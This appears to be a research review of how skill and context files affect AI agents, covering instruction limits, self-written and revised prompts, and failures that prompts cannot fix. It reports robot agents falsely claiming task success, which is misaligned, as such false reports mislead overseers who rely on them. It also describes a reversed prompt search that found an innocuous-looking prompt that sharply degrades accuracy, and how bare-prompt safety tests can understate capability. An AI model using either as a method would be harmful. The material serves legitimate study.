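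An agent can find most of what an overview contains by searching the repository, so the file saves it little work. In the hedge fund task, by contrast, agents without the file often couldn't find the right filings. The repository tasks also came with detailed descriptions, and the tests measured whether the code worked, not whether it followed the developers' conventions. A file that gets an agent to use the right tools or style may help a team without raising the test score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to specific requirements that the repository doesn't already document.

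*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which context files reduced time and token use for Codex agents, although other research found higher costs.

### Many rules at once

A long file usually contains more rules, and following all of them is harder than following a few. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. At 500, the best models included only 68% of them. According to the summary in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), some reasoning models followed nearly every instruction up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, while other models declined steadily from the beginning. At 150 to 200 instructions, models were most likely to miss the ones late in the list.

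The 68% is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports much better results from a 2026 repeat of the test. But models still break some rules when given many. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about the wording and layout of a text. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed every one.

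These two results are compatible, because small error rates compound over many rules just as they do over the steps of a task. If its errors were independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 only about 1.7% of the time. At 99% per rule, it would still follow all 80 only 45% of the time. A model can therefore be good at following individual rules and still break at least one in nearly every response. In some tasks this may not matter, such as a report with one keyword missing, but a missing requirement made many of the agents in the study of harmful files fail their tests.

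*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict between instructions is also an important factor in the decline. A request for a short answer may conflict with a request for three examples, and more instructions create more opportunities for such conflicts. Kutomanov removed this factor by using independent rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, still got worse as the number of rules grew, so the number alone can do damage, at least in a model like that. It could handle about 37 rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95%.

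Length can also make information harder to find, but only in documents much longer than a typical skill file. In a second experiment by Eliav, models answered questions about an invented world described in documents of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. They recalled facts almost perfectly up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Near their limits they mostly refused to answer and never invented a missing fact. The main text of a typical skill file is one or two percent as long as the documents on which recall began to fail.

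Finding a relevant rule may be harder than answering these recall questions, because the rule may use different words from the task. Kutomanov describes an older test of 13 models that removed the overlap in wording between the question and the text that answers it. With 32,000 tokens of context, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short inputs. Even if the skill file is short, a long session can reach that length through code, error messages and earlier steps. Other studies in Kutomanov's review found that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restores much of the lost performance.

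### Choosing from a library of files

In SkillsBench, agents had to decide whether to open a file, but the available files had been prepared for the task. An agent in everyday use may have dozens of files installed, most of them irrelevant to the current request. It has to recognise that one applies and pick it out.

*Skill-Use* (2026) placed the right file in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 files, with the others chosen at random. Agents nearly always opened the right file when it was the only one. Performance fell mostly between 1 and 10 files, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. Agents rarely opened a wrong file. More often they opened none, so larger libraries hurt mainly because agents went without the right file's help.

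Performance declines further with much larger libraries. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a controlled test in which accuracy in choosing the right file was about 96–98% with 16 to 32 files, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Grouping the files into a hierarchy helped. The point at which performance drops varies between models and tests. In *SkillCoach* (2026), which tested only the choice of files and not the tasks, one model kept choosing accurately until there were about 194 irrelevant files.

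None of these figures shows how much of the gain on real tasks survives when the agent has to choose for itself. *SkillBuffBench* aims to measure this by running each task under three conditions: with no file, with files that a person has selected, and with a whole library installed. If $P_\varnothing$, $P_S$ and $P_A$ are the average scores under these conditions, then

$$P_A - P_\varnothing = (P_S - P_\varnothing) - (P_S - P_A)$$

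The left side is the gain an agent gets from a library in ordinary use. The first term on the right is the gain from hand-picked files, which is roughly what SkillsBench measures, and the second is the loss from having the agent choose the files itself. If that loss is larger than the gain, the agent does worse with the library than without it.

The benchmark also runs every condition with and without memory of earlier successful attempts. An agent that remembers how it solved a similar problem may no longer need the file, or may need it only for the steps that went wrong. To separate the effects of models and harnesses, the team plans to run the same 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses. One of these, Ginkley, is a product of BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's employer.

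The November 2026 version describes the design but has no results yet. It has only four tasks, from materials science and biology. The full plan is 3,168 runs, with three per condition, but repeating the same four tasks can't show whether the results would hold in other fields. The team intends to add more tasks.

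## Can an agent write its own instructions?

People wrote the skill files that raised success in SkillsBench, and writing good ones takes time and expertise. An agent can also write its own instructions, but how well this works depends on whether it has earlier attempts to learn from. Agents that wrote instructions before attempting a task mostly gained nothing or did worse, while those that first saw the results of earlier attempts often improved a lot, though mainly on the tasks they had practised.

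### Skill files written before the first attempt

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested three agents with skill files the agents had written themselves. In the first session, the agent read the task, inspected its environment and wrote one or more skill files, using Anthropic's skill file on how to write them. It was instructed not to solve the task. In a second session, the agent started afresh and tried the task with only the new files.

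| Agent | No files | Self-written files | Files written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

With self-written files, success rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points lower than with no files. A few of the 261 planned runs per agent are missing, but counting them all as successes would raise the rates with self-written files by at most about three points. Claude also used a higher reasoning setting with these files than without files, which should have helped it if anything.

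The team then read the records of runs on tasks with extreme differences. The agent often never found its files, and in 10 of 12 audited runs from Codex and Gemini CLI it did not open or mention them. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing also took effort away from the task. On a task about converting a 3D scene, the first session produced and checked a correct result but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while that session was still writing the skill file.

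When agents did use their files, they could repeat mistakes stated there with confidence. One file described the measurements in a 3D scan as being in millimetres, so the agent converted them and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The file written by people warned against this assumption. However, the organisers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens the example. The self-written file that most clearly helped listed the faulty parts of a website and the page elements that the test would check, so it was closer to an answer key than to a procedure.

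These causes don't fully explain the drop. An agent that ignores its files should do about as well as one without any, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. They also wrote their files in advance, so the writing didn't use up resources needed for their later attempts.

The size of the loss may depend on how the agent writes its instructions. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three agents followed a fixed template to write an instruction file for each of 87 SkillsBench tasks before attempting it. With these files, GPT-5.5 went from 39 solved tasks to 35, Claude Opus 4.8 from 32 to 34, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 35 to 30. With one run per task, none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

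Text written by a language model can work better than text written by a person. Belikova and colleagues tested 13 models on data science tasks, and 11 did better with a skill file written by a language model than with one adapted from human sources. The models didn't have to find the file themselves.

### A robot agent that learned from its attempts

Sharma and colleagues chose five simulated robot tasks that GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed and gave it the record of one successful episode of each, including actions, screenshots and results. For each task, Astra wrote a reusable strategy in plain text, and a fresh session tried the task ten times with that text in its prompt. Astra then read the original episode, its first text and all ten graded attempts, and revised the strategy for another ten trials.

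| What Astra received | Average score | Tasks fully completed | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 53.5% | 19 of 50 | $27.60 |
| The successful episode itself | 73.0% | 32 of 50 | $30.55 |
| Text written from the episode | 62.5% | 26 of 50 | $30.76 |
| Text revised after ten graded attempts | 72.0% | 32 of 50 | $22.75 |

The rise from 19 to 32 completed tasks has a p-value of about 0.02, but neither round of writing made a clear difference on its own. Astra also got stuck less often, running out of time or steps in 5 trials instead of 19. The gains varied by task. Astra completed a beam assembly nine times instead of five, and two other tasks seven times instead of three, but it still succeeded only five times at setting up a laboratory machine.

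The revised text was the cheapest to use because Astra needed fewer model calls and didn't have to load a whole episode. However, the ten practice attempts used to produce it cost about $308 per task. Showing Astra the episode worked equally well but cost $7.80 more per trial, so the revised text would take about 40 trials to recover the cost of practice.

Astra failed all five of its trials on a sixth task, assembling a gamepad, so the team had no successful episode of it. Astra wrote a prompt from those failures and then succeeded in three of five new trials. After it revised the prompt using all ten attempts, it succeeded in five of five, and the cost per trial fell from $48.00 to $27.20.

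The difference between zero and five successes in five trials has a p-value of 0.008, which is good evidence that text can help an agent succeed at a task it has always failed. Some of the first five failures may have been bad luck, but the upper bound on Astra's true success rate after five failures is 45%, and even at that rate it would succeed five times in a row less than 2% of the time. However, the result comes from one task and 15 trials.

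### Did the outcomes make the difference?

The two experiments differ in that Astra's text went straight into its prompt and covered a single task rather than a type of task. But the most important difference is probably that Astra had outcomes to learn from. Before any attempt, an agent can write down only what it already believes or can find in the task's files. As with chain-of-thought, this adds no new facts about the environment, whereas the result of an attempt does.

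*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) similarly argues that rewriting a skill file without feedback can at best preserve the knowledge already in it. The paper's method therefore leaves the text unchanged. A model writes ten files from the topic alone, and a judge checks which items from the original file appear in them. A note then directs the agent to pay particular attention to the items that the model wouldn't have supplied itself. This improved every agent tested on SkillsBench.

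*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) offers a more direct test, because it compares several ways of producing skill files.

| Source of the skill files | Score |
|---|---|
| No files | 16.9% |
| Written once, before any attempt | 11.5% |
| Revised after each episode, using the agent's own feedback | 12.8% |
| Revised after several tasks, using the agent's own feedback | 16.2% |
| Extracted from records of attempts | 20.0% |
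| Revised after several tasks, using a teacher's feedback | 22.1% |

Records of attempts helped, but an agent that judged its own work after each episode did worse with the resulting files than with none. An agent therefore also needs to draw the right conclusions from its experience.

Learning from written feedback is older than skill files. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after each failed attempt and kept up to three of them in its prompt for the next. On AlfWorld's household games, a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. The agent solved 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds, about 22 percentage points more than the same agent retrying without reflections. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent scored 8 percentage points higher with reflections than when it saw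 only its previous attempt. But the agent always retried the same game or question it had reflected on, so these results don't show that the lessons help on others.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared learning with and without the correct answers. In its system, one model attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts, and a third adds the lessons to a growing list in the prompt. All three are copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, so the improvement can't come from a stronger model. The table shows results on test tasks after the system had learned from separate training tasks.

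| Benchmark | No lessons | Learned with correct answers | Learned without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| FiNER (labelling items in financial reports) | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

In AppWorld, the agent writes code that visibly works or fails, so it hardly needed the answers. In FiNER, it has to choose among 139 labels, and nothing indicates whether it chose correctly. Without the answers, it gained almost nothing, and its score fell to 67.3% when it learned during the test itself. The results on Formula fit this explanation less well, since the agent gained 15.5 points without seeing the answers. Perhaps a model can notice a wrong calculation more easily than a wrong label.

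Zhang and colleagues also found that the way a system stores its lessons affects its accuracy. An earlier system rewrote all its notes at every step. At one point it cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without any notes. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this by adding or changing individual notes.

Agents can sometimes get useful feedback without a test or an answer. *VISE* (2026) compares a skill file with the code of the tools it refers to, the task's requirements and the record of the run. Agents also have to change what they do in response to feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the models that improved most with feedback wrote more new code instead of relying on the code they had received.

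### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model revises a prompt many times without relying on its own assessment of the result.

1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set, which the model will learn from, and a selection set, which it will never read. Run the original prompt on the selection set and record its score on each task.
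2. Choose a prompt to improve from those found so far.
3. Run it on a few feedback tasks. Record the model's reasoning and actions, the scores, and any explanation from the test, such as an error message.
4. Give all this to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and revise the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If its average score is no higher, discard it. Otherwise, score it on the selection set and keep it.
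6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of runs is gone, then return the prompt with the best average score on the selection set.

The obvious choice in step 2 is the prompt with the best average, but this can leave the search stuck on one approach. GEPA instead finds the best score on each selection task and keeps only prompts that achieve at least one of these, removing any that another prompt beats or matches everywhere. If prompt $k$ has the best score on $f_k$ tasks, then

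$$P(\text{choose } k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

If prompt A is best on three tasks and prompt B on one, GEPA revises B a quarter of the time, because B may contain advice that A lacks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small model, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

On six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average test score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% with 24,000 runs per benchmark, several times as many as GEPA used. However, reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

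One of the prompts began as a single line asking for a search query. The revised prompt added that the first search often misses a document on a broader subject. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region next. The model had to see failed searches to come up with this advice.

The method improves whatever the score measures. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, the method found a prompt that contained harmless-looking trivia about honey and dolphins and cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on mathematics problems from 76% to 10%.

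### Finding the instruction at fault

A failed run doesn't show which line of a skill file to change, because an instruction may be wrong or the agent may have ignored a correct one. Tan and colleagues built SkillPlumber to separate these cases. After each failed run, one model labels every instruction as followed, not followed or not applicable, without knowing whether the run succeeded. A second model reads the labels, the record of the run and any permitted feedback from the test, then revises the file and predicts what the change will do. A fresh agent then retries the task, and the cycle repeats for up to five revisions.

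In one example, an agent had to report a total in US dollars. It saw that every order was in euros, decided no conversion was necessary, and failed the task. The instruction to use dollars was correct, so the revised prompt kept it and added that the agent must convert even when all orders share one currency.

Across 207 tasks from three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 solved 90 with the file it had written in advance and 143 after revisions. But revision stopped at the first success, so a lucky run counted as a successful revision. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 went from 35 solved to 59 with revisions, but it also solved 48 at least once when given five more runs with the original file. About half of the apparent gain on SkillsBench could come from having more tries.

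A better test is to run the final files again. The team reran them three times on the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its original file, and also tested two earlier revision systems.

| Skill file | Solved during revision | Average solved when run again |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber without the labels | 19 | 17.0 |
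| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

Almost all of SkillRevise's improvement disappeared, while most of SkillPlumber's remained. The labels themselves accounted for a gain of about five tasks per run, though the 95% interval is 0.3 to 9.7.

### Does the text help with other tasks and models?

Instructions that an agent revises on one task may fit that task too closely. SkillPlumber can't show whether this happens because, by design, it revises and tests each file on the same task. Astra's robot trials varied the objects' starting positions but kept the same tasks.

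Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise skill files on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, then tested the files on practised and new tasks. After narrow experience, one system's test pass rate rose 14.9 points on practised tasks but fell 2.7 points on new ones. Across the five systems, the average change on new tasks was −0.2 points after narrow experience and +4.9 after more varied experience. Much of the +4.9 average comes from one system that gained 18.0 points, and two systems did slightly worse with varied experience.

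GEPA offers better evidence that lessons can carry over to new tasks, because its gains were measured on test questions not used to write or choose the prompt. These questions were still of the same kind as the training tasks.

Text can also help a model that didn't write it. When Agrawal and colleagues gave prompts developed with Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9.0-point gain came from one benchmark. Tan and colleagues tested two other models with GPT-5.5's revised files on the same 52 tasks.

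| Skill file | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, before revision | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5's, after revision | 17 | 18 |
| The model's own, after revision | 26 | 22 |

The borrowed files helped, but each model did better with a file revised from its own runs. Some revisions probably correct habits that only one model has. Basing the file on several models' runs can reduce this problem. In an experiment by Belikova and colleagues, skill files based on several models' attempts reached 73.1% on test tasks, compared with at most 59.4% for files based on a single model's. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its method also reduces the loss by 4–7% when text is transferred from a strong model to a weak one.

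Sometimes the goal is a prompt that closely fits particular tasks. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on the same tasks it had to solve, writing fast programs for an AMD chip. Without GEPA, GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity, even after up to ten rounds of corrections. The best programs found during the search averaged 30.52%, and a single prompt from the search achieved 26.85% when GPT-4o used it for all the tasks. The advice in that prompt came partly from GPT-4o's failures and partly from technical manuals, since software could add relevant passages to the feedback when a program failed.

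## Which failures can no instruction repair?

Prompts can supply a missing step or fact, but they help much less when an agent moves too imprecisely, misjudges whether it has finished, or slips somewhere in a long sequence of easy steps. Training, better tools or an outside check usually work better for these failures. The limits aren't fixed, because newer models can do things that older ones couldn't do with any prompt people tried. Some apparent clumsiness also comes from a poor choice of method, which a prompt can change.

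### Movements that words can't supply

The clearest example comes from SIMA Team, which tested two Gemini models without gameplay training and found that neither succeeded on more than 7.0% of tasks. SIMA 2, which is built on the weaker of the two models but trained on gameplay, came close to the success rates of experienced human players. The team concluded that acting in game worlds is a distinct ability that developers have to train.

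The test doesn't show how much a good explanation of the tasks would have helped, because the team put its considerable work on the prompts into getting the models to write actions in the right format. Training also taught SIMA 2 facts about the games, so a lack of motor skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

The difference between knowing what to do and being able to do it is easier to see in fights. Lumine never beat a flying enemy in *Genshin Impact*, although it chose the right character for the fight. SIMA 2 was also weak at combat, partly because the movements are difficult. To hunt a deer in *Valheim*, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. A prompt can include these steps. But if the deer runs, the agent has to make split-second decisions, and a description of the chase won't make it react faster.

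Written instructions don't immediately make people good at a game either. SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, a Viking survival game. The participants read instructions on the mechanics and controls but got no advice on particular tasks. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts because players learn a game's basics within two or three tasks. It also warned against comparing these scores directly with SIMA 2's, since people more often ran out of time and agents more often explored badly. Still, the results suggest that players learn things from practice that they don't learn from written instructions.

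SIMA Team's 7.0% dates from 2025, and general models have since improved at controlling robots. In simulated tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed almost half of the subtasks without a separate robot policy. How a model controls the robot can also matter. Sharma and colleagues cite a test in which general models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in LIBERO, a common robot benchmark, when they commanded the gripper directly. In another test, an agent with a 3D visual interface had a 96.7% success rate on three LIBERO tasks. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the interface may explain only part of the difference. On the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, the same interface raised Astra's score by just 1.5 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 6.8.

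At its highest reasoning setting, Astra took about 40 seconds per movement command with this interface. Some of SIMA Team's tasks had time limits of three seconds, so Astra's success at slow, careful robot tasks doesn't show that it could win a fight in a video game.

### Imprecise movements and false claims of success

Sharma and colleagues also labelled each of their robot agents' failures by the first thing that went wrong: the agent misread the scene, chose a poor approach, or carried out a good approach imprecisely. In one task, the agent had to place a beam with a sideways error of no more than 0.6 mm. If it got within 25 mm and 6° of the target but missed that tolerance, the team provisionally labelled the failure as imprecision. A person or a vision-language model then checked the label.

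The last column of the table compares 50 trials by Astra without help to 50 trials with the strategy text that Astra had revised after graded attempts.

| Failure | Share of attempted subtasks | Effect of the revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the scene | 2–6%, depending on the agent | Not reported separately |
| Chose a poor approach | 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Trials that ran out of time or steps fell from 19 to 5 |
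| Carried out a good approach imprecisely | 20% for Astra, 29% for Sol | Little change on the two tasks with precise placement |
| Claimed success falsely | 24% for Astra, 39% for Claude Opus 5 | 12 failed trials ended this way before, 13 after |

The last row overlaps with the others, because an agent can make any of the first three mistakes and then claim success.

The agents' choice of approach improved most, which makes sense because an approach can be described in words. An agent may not think of a better approach on its own. After a wrong approach, Sol chose another wrong one on 76% of its next tries and succeeded on 2%. Astra got useful ideas from a successful episode in its context, such as which block to pick up first and how far apart to space the others.

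Imprecision is harder to fix with instructions. The agents could often report how far off they were, and one noted that its gripper was 3–4 mm off centre, but this didn't remove the error. Other agents could likewise state a rule and still fail the task. Retrying did help, and Astra succeeded on 33% of the attempts that followed an imprecise one. The revised prompt made little difference. With it, Astra assembled a stool in four of ten trials instead of three, and set up the laboratory machine in five of ten, the same as before.

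However, an assembly can fail for reasons other than imprecise movement. A better prompt was enough to fix Astra's first five failures at the gamepad assembly, so imprecise movement did not cause them.

The agents made false claims of success even though the prompt warned them that ending the episode was final and told them to inspect the scene first. The guide to the visual interface also recommended camera views for confirming that an object had left the table. In the main test, Astra ended 60 episodes claiming success, but it had not solved the task in 20 of them.

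The revised text may have helped slightly more than it appears from the table. Because Astra ran out of time less often, it declared success in 45 trials instead of 31, and the share of those declarations that were false fell from 39% to 29%. A difference this small could easily be chance. An outside check would address the problem more directly, if it is more reliable than the agent's own judgement.

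Extra planning doesn't seem to help with movement either. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested general models that controlled robots. In one version, the model planned as it went. In another, a separate call first divided the task into subtasks, which the model then carried out in order. The separate plan took longer and did not improve performance. A medium reasoning setting also worked better than a high one.

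### Long puzzles with the method in the prompt

An agent can also fail at a task simply because the task is long, even if each step is easy. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with puzzles of varying length, including the Towers of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

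Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their success rates fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Success still collapsed at about the same size on both puzzles. The team found this surprising, since devising a method should take more computation than following one. They concluded that the models had a limited ability to follow logical steps.

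*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the tests didn't separate reasoning from other constraints. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the team counted every attempt at it as a failure. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the result with the supplied algorithm, which came from the other two puzzles. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

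Lawsen also argued that models stopped because the list of moves was too long, and some models wrote that they would cut the answer short for this reason. But at about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within an output limit of 64,000 tokens, and most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. The models could evidently specify the method. This doesn't show that they could have carried it out move by move, but an agent that can run code wouldn't need to. Running code repairs the failure here, and an instruction helps mainly if it gets the agent to do so.

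### When the agent has both the plan and the facts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes a test that isolates execution by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary, which serves as the background knowledge and gives each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, which serve as the plan, and has to add their numbers to a running total.

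If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing a task without error falls to $s$ after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With $s = 50\%$, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the manageable task ten times as long.

Real models did worse than this formula would predict from their first answers. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got nearly every first turn right, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that drop, so the model's accuracy must have fallen over those turns.

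To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with correct ones, or made a chosen share of them wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made. Very large models handled a long history well if it was correct, but past mistakes still made them less accurate, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

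Prompting the models to verify their own answers did not fully stop past mistakes from affecting later answers. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, and Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show it. The system that Meyerson and colleagues used to make a million correct moves avoids the problem in a similar way, by starting a new model call for each move.

The team also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models had the same plan and facts, so the differences came from how reliably they carried out the steps.

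### Why success can collapse suddenly

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest that a sudden drop from near-perfect performance to almost none can come from an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure to understand the task. In long, repetitive tasks, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens among many similar ones. In their account, it does this slightly inaccurately each time, the errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

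Their formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate $r$, and the other, $q$, is roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the answer. For $q = 2$, the formula becomes

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

The table shows what this gives for $r = 0.00001$, a value chosen for illustration. For comparison, the middle column uses a constant error rate per step that gives the same accuracy at length 400.

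| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 68% | 92% |
| 400 | 46% | 46% |
| 800 | 22% | 14% |

With accumulating errors, someone who tested only lengths up to 100 would see almost no mistakes and no warning of the collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In a version of the Towers of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and the prompt specified exactly how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. The good fit shows that a collapse can occur without any sudden loss of reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the mechanism behind the formula causes the errors.

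Prompts can fix some of these errors. For multiplication, the two researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 352 becomes $3x^2 + 5x + 2$. Each digit then has a label for its place, which makes it harder to confuse with the others. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The polynomial form made each step easier to do correctly, though the prompt added no facts about multiplication.

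### Results from 2026

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. They gave the models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and used a separate model call for each move. Most moves had an error rate near zero. But on larger puzzles, a few moves had error rates above 50%, and the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Voting can't correct such a move, so one is enough to block the whole solution.

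The difficult moves were largely different for each model, so they aren't inherently difficult. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model consider several moves together. When its answers for a move disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and the system held a vote on the move in question. This let OpenAI's o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it made every move in isolation. Neither method changed the strategy in the prompt.

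*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports a similar decline in arithmetic. Reasoning models became less accurate as the procedures they had to follow got longer, but the tests did not include commercial frontier models.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as the next-best model, so results from 2025 are a poor guide to current limits. The experiments show that long tasks can fail even when the prompt contains everything the model needs to know, but they don't show how long a task must be before today's best models fail this way.

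### How to find the missing ingredient

These results suggest a way to work out why a particular agent fails. Suppose a robot gets the instruction "make toast", puts the bagel in the toaster oven, closes the door and stops.

1. **Test the subtask alone.** Start from a fresh scene and ask only for "turn the knob on the oven". Try a few wordings and include any fact the movement depends on, for example that the knob has to be pushed in first. If the robot still usually fails, it probably lacks the skill or the precision.
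2. **Name the step.** Return the robot to the state in which it stopped, with the bagel in the closed oven, and give it the same short instruction.
3. **Supply the fact.** Return it to that state again, but this time keep the original goal and add "The oven heats only after someone turns its knob."

The third test is necessary because a robot told to turn the knob doesn't need to know that the oven requires it. If the robot then turns the knob, its earlier failure could have come either from not knowing this fact or from knowing it and not acting on it.

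| Subtask alone | Step named | Fact added | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Motor skill or precision |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The skill in this particular state |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The choice of the next step |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The fact |

In the first case, the agent needs training, a better interface or a tool. In the second, moving the arm back to a more familiar position may help. In the third, a coach or a planner can choose the next step, and in the fourth, a sentence in the prompt is enough.

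If the agent succeeds at every subtask separately but not at the whole task, where it fails can help identify the cause. If it fails at a different point each time, small errors are probably building up, and the remedy is to use a fresh context for each step or a program for the repetitive part. If it keeps failing at the same point, the cause is probably one difficult step. If it stops early and reports success, the experimenter should compare its reports with an independent check of the result.

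Each of these tests needs repeated runs, alongside new runs with the original instruction. If runs are expensive, the experimenter can start by supplying the steps and the facts together, as Sinha and colleagues did. If the agent still fails, missing information is unlikely to be the main problem, unless the prompt has become so long that it causes new errors. If the agent succeeds, the experimenter can remove one piece of help at a time to see which one it needed.

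## What does success with help show about a model's abilities?

Success with help is evidence about the part of the task that the help left to the model. For example, a robot that turns the oven knob only when someone names that step has shown that it can turn knobs, but not that it can make toast on its own. This matters most in safety testing, where developers may take an agent's failures as evidence that it can't do something dangerous. If the testers gave the agent only a short instruction, it might have succeeded with a better explanation.

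### Why a failed test may give false reassurance

Developers test whether their models could help with harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer networks. Let $p(h)$ be a model's true success rate with the help $h$, which includes both the prompt and the harness. A test with a bare prompt $h_0$ measures $p(h_0)$, but the risk depends on the best result that anyone is likely to get:

$$C(H) = \max_{h \in H} p(h)$$

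Here $H$ is the set of prompts and harnesses that users could realistically try. It includes the bare prompt, so $C(H)$ is at least $p(h_0)$ and may be far higher. Running the bare prompt more times improves the estimate of $p(h_0)$ but doesn't measure how well the model would do with other prompts.

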